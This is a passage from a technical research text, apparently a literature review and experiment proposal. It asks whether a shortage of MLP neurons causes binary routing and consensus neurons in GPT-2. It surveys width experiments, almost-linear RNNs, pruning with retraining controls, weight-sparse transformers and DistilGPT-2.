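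If the largest step stayed constant across widths, the result would be harder to interpret. It would count against the capacity hypothesis between 768 and 12,288 neurons, but it wouldn't show that the division is useful, which the organizational account also claims. Training a model with a penalty on coordinated firing and checking whether its loss gets worse would test that claim.

If the division between tokens became sharper in wider models, that would be the opposite of what the capacity hypothesis predicts. Superposition theory could explain why single neurons became clearer, but it makes no firm prediction about the division.

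### What existing width experiments found

Several groups have already varied MLP width and measured how neurons behave, but none of them tested which neurons switch together.

The closest match to the first set is an experiment with T5, a transformer with an encoder for the input text and a decoder for the output. T5 Base has the same model width, hidden width and number of layers per stack as GPT-2 Small. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) changed only the hidden width. In wider MLPs, a smaller percentage but a larger number of neurons fired on each token. Wild and Anderson found the same fall in percentage in their six-layer models with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 neurons per MLP.

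If a wider MLP uses a lower percentage of its neurons, the extra neurons aren't necessarily spare capacity. Wild and Anderson counted how many neurons each MLP used and trained a new model whose MLPs had exactly that many. The first MLP used 7,455 of its 32,768 neurons in the original model and 1,364 of its 7,455 in the new one. The new model performed substantially worse, yet most of its MLPs left about the same fraction of neurons unused as before. Even a reduction in width that harms performance therefore doesn't force a model to use every neuron, so counting active neurons isn't enough to tell whether an MLP is short of capacity.

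They also found that late layers come closer to what they call a binary representation, where the information lies in which neurons are on. In the last MLP, 95.6% of neurons fired at least once in a batch, but only 3.0% fired on a typical token. These neurons are mostly off, unlike Balogh's consensus neurons, so on/off features at the end of a model can differ greatly from his pattern.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how clear single neurons are in models of different widths. A language model described each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. In their ordinary ReLU models, which don't limit how many neurons can fire, the average score over 100 neurons was 0.565 with 256 neurons per MLP, 0.605 with 1,024 and 0.667 with 8,192. This rise with width fits the superposition prediction,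 but the 95% confidence intervals of neighboring widths overlap, and each score comes from a single training run.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained an MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one with 8,192, in which only eight neurons could fire on each token. Each neuron in the smaller MLP took 80% of its activity from about 150 neurons in the larger one. This mixing could come from the smaller MLP's reduced width or from its lack of a limit on how many neurons could fire.

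The same method could test the capacity hypothesis with less compute. An experimenter could train MLPs of several widths to imitate the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. If a wide imitation divided the tokens more gradually, that would support the hypothesis. A sharp division at every width would be less informative, because the imitations might have copied it from the original.

Adding neurons may also increase capacity less than proportionally. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, measured how many directions MLP activity uses in LLaMA, GPT-2 and nGPT models. They used two measures, soft rank and hard rank. Soft rank gives more weight to weak directions, those with little variance. For example, if activity has variances of 8, 1 and 1 in three directions, adding ten directions with a variance of 0.1 raises the soft rank from 1.9 to 3.0 but the hard rank only from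 1.5 to 1.8. As MLPs got wider, soft rank followed an almost perfect power law, while hard rank grew more slowly than width and varied a lot. Much of the added width therefore seems to go into weak directions. If the strong directions matter most for routing, going from 3,072 to 5,120 neurons may be too small a change to test the capacity hypothesis.

### Recurrent networks with a few nonlinear units

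A more direct way to limit nonlinearity is to make most of a network linear. The Max Planck Society's press release *AI benefits from measured non-linearity* (2026) describes models in which a few nonlinear units act as "flexible switches" between linear modes of processing. It is based on Brenner and Koppe's study *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (2025), which a peer-reviewed journal published in January 2026.

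Their networks are recurrent, meaning that they process a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. The state has M numbers, and at each step it becomes

z_t = A · z_(t−1) + W · Φ(z_(t−1)) + C · s_t + h

where s_t is the new input, A, W and C are learned matrices, and h is a learned constant. The function Φ applies ReLU to P of the M numbers and leaves the others unchanged. The on/off states of these P units define up to 2^P regions, and the network is linear within each one. Brenner and Koppe varied P from zero to M while keeping M fixed.

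- In one task, the network had to repeat eight symbols after a delay of 200 steps. Linear networks did better than chance but never became accurate. A single nonlinear unit often gave perfect recall, and performance was worst when all units were nonlinear.
- In another, the network had to add two marked numbers from a long series. Linear networks can't do this. One nonlinear unit reduced the error by orders of magnitude, by shifting the state whenever a marked number arrived.
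- On 11 cognitive tasks learned together, linear networks solved two. A single nonlinear unit improved accuracy on nearly all of them.
- For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, 100 nonlinear units were not significantly better than none.

Networks with few nonlinear units found compact solutions. With ten nonlinear units, the network that repeated symbols used a small subset of its 1,024 possible on/off patterns, while fully nonlinear networks spread their solutions over hundreds of regions. This resembles the capacity hypothesis, since the networks with few nonlinear units had a few clear modes, while those with more had many finer divisions.

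Part of this result follows from the design, because a single ReLU unit has only two states. The benefits of having few nonlinear units also fit the organizational account, since clear switching helped the networks learn from little data. With 20 training examples per task, networks with one to eight nonlinear units did much better than fully nonlinear ones on most of the 11 tasks, but the fully nonlinear networks did best with 500 examples per task.

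The comparison with GPT-2 also depends on how many nonlinear units count as few. The network in the 11-task experiment had 64 units in total, so eight nonlinear units meant one for every eight dimensions of the state. At the same ratio, a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream would have 96 neurons per MLP, far fewer than the 768 in the narrowest model proposed above. Adding models with 96 and 192 neurons per MLP would bring the experiment into the range where Brenner and Koppe saw the clearest switching.

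They also found that fully nonlinear networks often moved a unit's average activity far from zero, so that the unit stayed on one side of its threshold and behaved linearly. Consensus neurons, which fire by default, might therefore be a sign of too many nonlinear units, the opposite of what the capacity hypothesis proposes. This is speculative, because the consensus neurons in GPT-2 Small do switch off on many tokens.

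Brenner and Koppe caution that the role of nonlinearity is harder to interpret when it acts between layers, as in a transformer, than when it acts within the recurrence. They ran only preliminary tests on a simplified transformer.

A follow-up on the same kind of network, *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026), measures simplicity by the number of regions the network visits rather than by its number of nonlinear units. This count would also suit the width experiment. A group of eight neurons has 256 possible on/off patterns, and the number needed to cover 95% of tokens would show how finely the group divides the tokens.

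### Public models that already vary in width

Some of the test can be done without new training. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of their models, with copies saved at every 10% of training. In 28 of them, a built-in limit determines how many neurons can fire, so they are unsuitable for studying coordination that a model learns by itself. The other seven are ordinary ReLU transformers with hidden widths from 256 to 16,384, all with five layers and a model width of 256.

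These seven models would allow a full search for the pattern across a 64-fold range of widths, and a rough comparison at equal loss using the saved copies. But the models share one random seed and one learning-rate schedule, so a steady trend could come from a learning rate that suits some widths better than others. Training also reset neurons that almost never fired, which could affect the wide models more. The children's stories use simple language, so even a narrow MLP might have enough neurons for them.

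Google's original T5 models are a second option at a much larger scale. T5-Large, T5-3B and T5-11B all have 24 layers in each stack and a model width of 1,024, but their MLP hidden widths are 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536. They also differ in the number of attention heads, which grows from 16 to 32 to 128. The last MLP of the decoder would be the natural place to search.

The MLPs in both families have no bias. A neuron without a bias can fire by default only if its input contains a component that stays nearly constant across tokens. Not finding consensus neurons in these models would therefore be weaker evidence than not finding them in a GPT-2 model.

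The Pythia models have biases and use GELU, and they include two pairs with equal depth. The 410M and 1.4B models have 24 layers, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models have 32. Hidden width is four times model width in these models, so the two grow together within each pair. Comparing the models in each pair could show whether the pattern weakens with width when depth stays the same, but not which of the two widths is responsible.

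## Pruning larger models as a test

Balogh's other suggested test is to put a larger model "under capacity pressure", for example by pruning it, and see whether binary routing returns. He does not describe the design further.

Unlike training new models, pruning lets us compare how each surviving neuron fires on the same tokens before and after the change. However, pruning can bring the pattern back only if the unpruned model lacks it, and Balogh's comparison doesn't establish that. The experiment therefore has to begin with a full search for the pattern in the unpruned model.

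### Removing neurons and removing single weights

Structured pruning removes whole neurons. In an MLP, this means deleting a neuron's row of W_in, its entry in b_in and its column of W_out, which reduces the hidden width. Unstructured pruning sets single weights to zero and usually leaves the number of neurons unchanged. Zeroing a random half of the weights in one of GPT-2 Medium's MLPs would leave all 4,096 neurons in place, but each would take input from only about 512 of the residual stream's 1,024 dimensions.

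Removing whole neurons tests the capacity hypothesis more directly than removing single weights, because the hypothesis is about having too few neurons. Removing single weights also changes when neurons fire, which makes the results harder to interpret. Consider a neuron with input weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. For the stream vector (1, 2), its input is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so it does not fire. If we delete the weight of −1, the input becomes 1 and the neuron fires. This new response results from deleting the weight, not from a shortage of neurons.

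### Why retraining is necessary

Pruning one MLP without retraining leaves the firing of its surviving neurons unchanged. If we prune all 24 MLPs in Medium, the surviving neurons in every MLP after the first receive altered inputs, and some will fire differently. Those differences come only from the altered inputs, because without retraining the model can't learn a new solution.

Even without retraining, pruning can make the pattern look stronger. The pruning method may be more likely to keep neurons that already switch sharply. The measure is also biased because fewer neurons contribute to the nonlinear residual after pruning. Any eight neurons make up 0.2% of an MLP with 4,096 neurons but 0.5% of one with 1,536, so their on/off states will tend to predict the residual better in the smaller MLP, even if the neurons themselves haven't changed. The same bias would make the pattern look stronger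 in the narrower models in a comparison of models trained at different widths.

Some methods adjust only the output weights after pruning. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes the neurons with the smallest outputs, then refits the remaining output weights to reduce the error. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) prunes MLPs with 4,096 neurons, freezes the input weights and biases of the neurons it keeps, and trains only the output weights and output bias. Neither procedure can change a neuron's condition for firing, because that condition depends on its input weights.

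The capacity hypothesis is about what training does when neurons are scarce, so a fair test has to retrain the input weights too. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) shows that such retraining can give surviving neurons new roles. The researchers removed neurons that represented location names from two small language models, DistilGPT2 and DistilBERT, and retrained the models for eight epochs (passes through the training data). Other neurons then came to represent location names. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" in the original model came to respond to "Maltese" as well. This fits superposition theory's prediction that surviving neurons represent more features, but it doesn't show whether they switch more sharply.

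A model's performance immediately after pruning is also a poor predictor of its performance after retraining. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) compared a model pruned only in width with one pruned in both width and depth. Their ranking reversed within the first 200 steps of retraining.

### A design for GPT-2 Medium

The experiment would prune every MLP in GPT-2 Medium from 4,096 neurons to 3,072 and, in a separate version, to 1,536. An MLP with 3,072 neurons is as wide as those in GPT-2 Small. But pruning leaves the model width at 1,024, so the number of neurons per dimension falls from 4 to 3 in the first version and 1.5 in the second.

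| Model | Neurons per MLP | Retraining | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Medium | 4,096 | None | Shows whether the pattern is already there |
| Unpruned Medium | 4,096 | Yes | Measures the effect of more training |
| Randomly pruned | 3,072 or 1,536 | None | Measures the effect of altered inputs and fewer contributing neurons |
| Randomly pruned | 3,072 or 1,536 | Yes | Tests the capacity hypothesis |
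| Pruned by a score | 3,072 or 1,536 | Yes | Measures the effect of selection |
| Partly reset | 4,096 | Yes | Separates damage from lost capacity |
| Trained narrow | 3,072 or 1,536 | Normal training from the start | Shows whether having been wider matters |

The partly reset model is a control for the disruption that pruning causes. We give the randomly chosen neurons new random weights instead of deleting them, so the model loses what those neurons had learned but keeps all 4,096 neurons. If it develops the same pattern as the pruned model, the cause is recovery from damage rather than limited capacity.

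All retrained models should see the same text for the same number of steps. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) used 94 billion tokens to retrain a model with about 4 billion parameters and 380 billion for one with about 8 billion, or roughly 24 and 48 tokens per parameter. At those ratios, GPT-2 Medium with 1,536 neurons per MLP, which would have about 220 million parameters, might need roughly 5 to 10 billion tokens.

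The experimenter should also check how much retraining changed the surviving neurons' input weights. If a neuron's new weights have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original ones, their direction has turned by only about 8 degrees. A lack of new switching would then be weak evidence against the capacity hypothesis, because the neurons would hardly have adapted.

Random pruning makes a positive result more convincing. If Medium already had a group of eight neurons like the one in Small, all eight would survive the cut to 3,072 neurons about 10% of the time (0.75⁸) and the cut to 1,536 only 0.04% of the time. A complete pattern after retraining would therefore usually be at least partly new. The test would still need several models, because repeating the random cut on one model isn't a substitute. The five GPT-2 Medium models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, each trained from a different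 random seed, would be suitable.

A version of this test that needs less compute would prune only the last MLP, Layer 23, and retrain it with the rest of the model frozen. Its inputs would stay the same, so any new firing pattern would have to come from its own weights. The other layers also couldn't compensate for the pruned neurons.

The models trained narrow from the start are necessary because pruning may lead to a different solution. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tentatively found in *On the creation of narrow AI* that pruning produced better small, specialized models than training from scratch. In their experiments on an artificial task, how much different skills shared neurons also depended strongly on the random seed.

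### The selection problem

Most pruning methods score each neuron and remove those with the lowest scores. If switch-like neurons get high scores, the pruned model will contain a larger share of them even if retraining creates none.

Many pruning scores depend on the size of a neuron's output. *SPQ* (2026) uses the average absolute or squared output, and *Prune, Update and Trim* also uses squares. Suppose one neuron outputs 0.5 on 80% of tokens, somewhat like a consensus neuron, and another outputs 4 on 10% of tokens, somewhat like N2123. Both output zero on all other tokens. Their average absolute outputs are both 0.4, but their average squared outputs are 0.2 and 1.6. A method based on squares will remove the first neuron before the second, and could therefore preserve exception neurons while destroying the consensus group.

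The score in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) is even closer to the one Balogh uses in his search. It measures how much more strongly a neuron responds to one set of prompts than to another, and neurons that score below a threshold are removed. Balogh ranks neurons by the difference in their firing rates between highly nonlinear and linear tokens. If the two sets of prompts differed in how many highly nonlinear tokens they contained, pruning would already have selected neurons partly by Balogh's criterion.

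Scores based on loss have a different bias. Michaud and colleagues prune the neurons whose removal changes the loss least. N2123 would score low on this measure despite its large output, because GPT-2 Small predicts almost as well without it.

Merging neurons instead of deleting them doesn't solve the problem either. *DOTResize* (2025) can combine the signals of discarded neurons with those of similar neurons that it keeps, but it still keeps the ones with the largest activations. Random pruning avoids this selection. For any other method, we can check how the surviving neurons fired in the original model. If they already showed the pattern there, selection is enough to explain why the pruned model shows it.

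### What the results would leave open

The clearest positive result would be binary routing that is absent from the original GPT-2 Medium, appears after random pruning and retraining, and stays absent from the unpruned and partly reset models. This would show that losing neurons can cause binary routing, but not that a shortage of neurons caused it in GPT-2 Small, which never had more than 3,072 per MLP. If the models trained narrow from the start didn't develop binary routing, that would be a good reason to doubt that a shortage caused it in GPT-2 Small.

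A positive result also wouldn't show whether capacity should be measured by the number of neurons or the number per dimension, because pruning reduces both. It wouldn't rule out a role for usefulness either. A sharp division between tokens might help at every width, but its benefits might outweigh its drawbacks only when neurons are scarce.

A negative result could mean that Medium still has enough capacity after pruning. With 24 layers, it may spread the removed neurons' computation over other MLPs and attention. The retrained neurons might also stay close to their old solution even though a sharper one would now be better. If the models trained narrow from the start have the pattern and the pruned models don't, the pruned models' earlier training is the likely reason. If neither group has it, the result counts against the capacity hypothesis at these widths.

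If the first search finds the pattern in the original Medium, the experiment would then test whether pruning makes the pattern sharper. The finding would already contradict one part of the capacity hypothesis, that Medium is wide enough to avoid sharp switching.

### Transformers trained with few weights

No published study appears to have run this experiment, and none of the studies below measured coordinated switching. The closest evidence comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They gradually lowered the number they kept, usually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

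For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could solve the task with all other components fixed at their average values. At equal training loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. One circuit, which chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, uses just two MLP neurons and one attention head.

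Small circuits don't have to be binary, so a test in the appendix is more relevant. Gao and colleagues replaced each component's output with one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below a threshold, and measured the loss on the task. Larger models generally tolerated this better when the number of nonzero weights was fixed, although the results were very noisy. Models with more nonzero weights also tolerated it better when the total size was fixed.

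Both trends count against a simple version of the capacity hypothesis, since the components became easier to describe as on or off when the models had more capacity. But the test covered single components, including parts of attention, in tasks with only two possible answers. It didn't examine which neurons fire together. The models are also built to keep only the largest quarter of the activations in most locations, so their neurons can't fire independently. This makes the released models poorly suited to a search for consensus neurons.

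A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), explains a much larger share of individual weights in sparse models than in ordinary ones. This result also concerns how interpretable individual parts are, rather than how they work together.

### Pruning finished models

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) removes individual weights from three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, without retraining them. It trains sparse autoencoders on the residual stream before and after pruning, then counts how many features have a close match in the pruned model. In Llama 3.2 1B with 30% of its weights removed, 95.7% of the rarest features survived, compared with 56.5% of the most frequent ones. Perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9, so severe damage to the model can't explain the difference.

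If neurons behaved like the autoencoder features, pruning would tend to preserve exception neurons and disrupt consensus neurons. However, the difference between rare and common features may come partly from the autoencoders. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features. The comparisons between original and pruned models, where the match rate was often above 50%, appear to use the same seed for both autoencoders. Rare features get fewer training updates, so they may match simply because they stayed close to a shared starting point. Repeating the comparison with different seeds would test this.

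*Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) is closer to Balogh's work in that it compares the activations of individual MLP neurons before and after pruning. In OPT-6.7B and Llama-3-8B, pruning weakened activations on a sentiment task but left them fairly stable on a set of reasoning questions. The comparison measures how strongly individual neurons respond, so it can't show whether pruning changes which neurons are active together.

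### DistilGPT-2 and other compressed models

DistilGPT-2 has six layers and learned to imitate the predictions of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, a kind of training called distillation. Both models have a width of 768, so comparing them shows the effect of reducing depth rather than width.

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2 Small and DistilGPT-2 on two tasks. The first is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. GPT-2 Small succeeded 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. The second is to complete a range of years with a later year. Here accuracy fell only from 94.0% in GPT-2 Small to 87.3% in DistilGPT-2, and an attention head in Layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 closely reproduced the behavior of one in Layer 9 of GPT-2 Small.

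Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, found that DistilGPT-2 depends more heavily on single components than GPT-2 Small does. On a task of continuing number sequences, disabling the attention head that detects numbers reduced DistilGPT-2's preference for the right answer by 88%, compared with 33% for the corresponding head in GPT-2 Small. One MLP in DistilGPT-2 also seemed to combine the work of two in GPT-2 Small. This resembles the capacity hypothesis in that the smaller model concentrates its work in fewer parts. But the analysis treats each MLP as a single unit, so it can't show how the neurons inside it switch.

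DistilGPT-2 could still help test the last-layer account, which predicts that the switching pattern will appear in its final MLP, Layer 5. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the residual stream at this layer is more similar to the one at GPT-2 Small's Layer 11 than at its Layer 5 (0.79 versus 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match). But DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every second layer of GPT-2 Small, so it could have inherited any such pattern instead of developing it independently.

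The most important variable here is the ratio of hidden width to model width. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) varied this ratio by pruning MLP neurons from Llama-3.2 models, but it studied the effect on the models' capabilities, not on coordinated firing. Since Llama's neurons are gated, pruned versions of GPT-2 Medium would allow a more direct comparison with Balogh's results.
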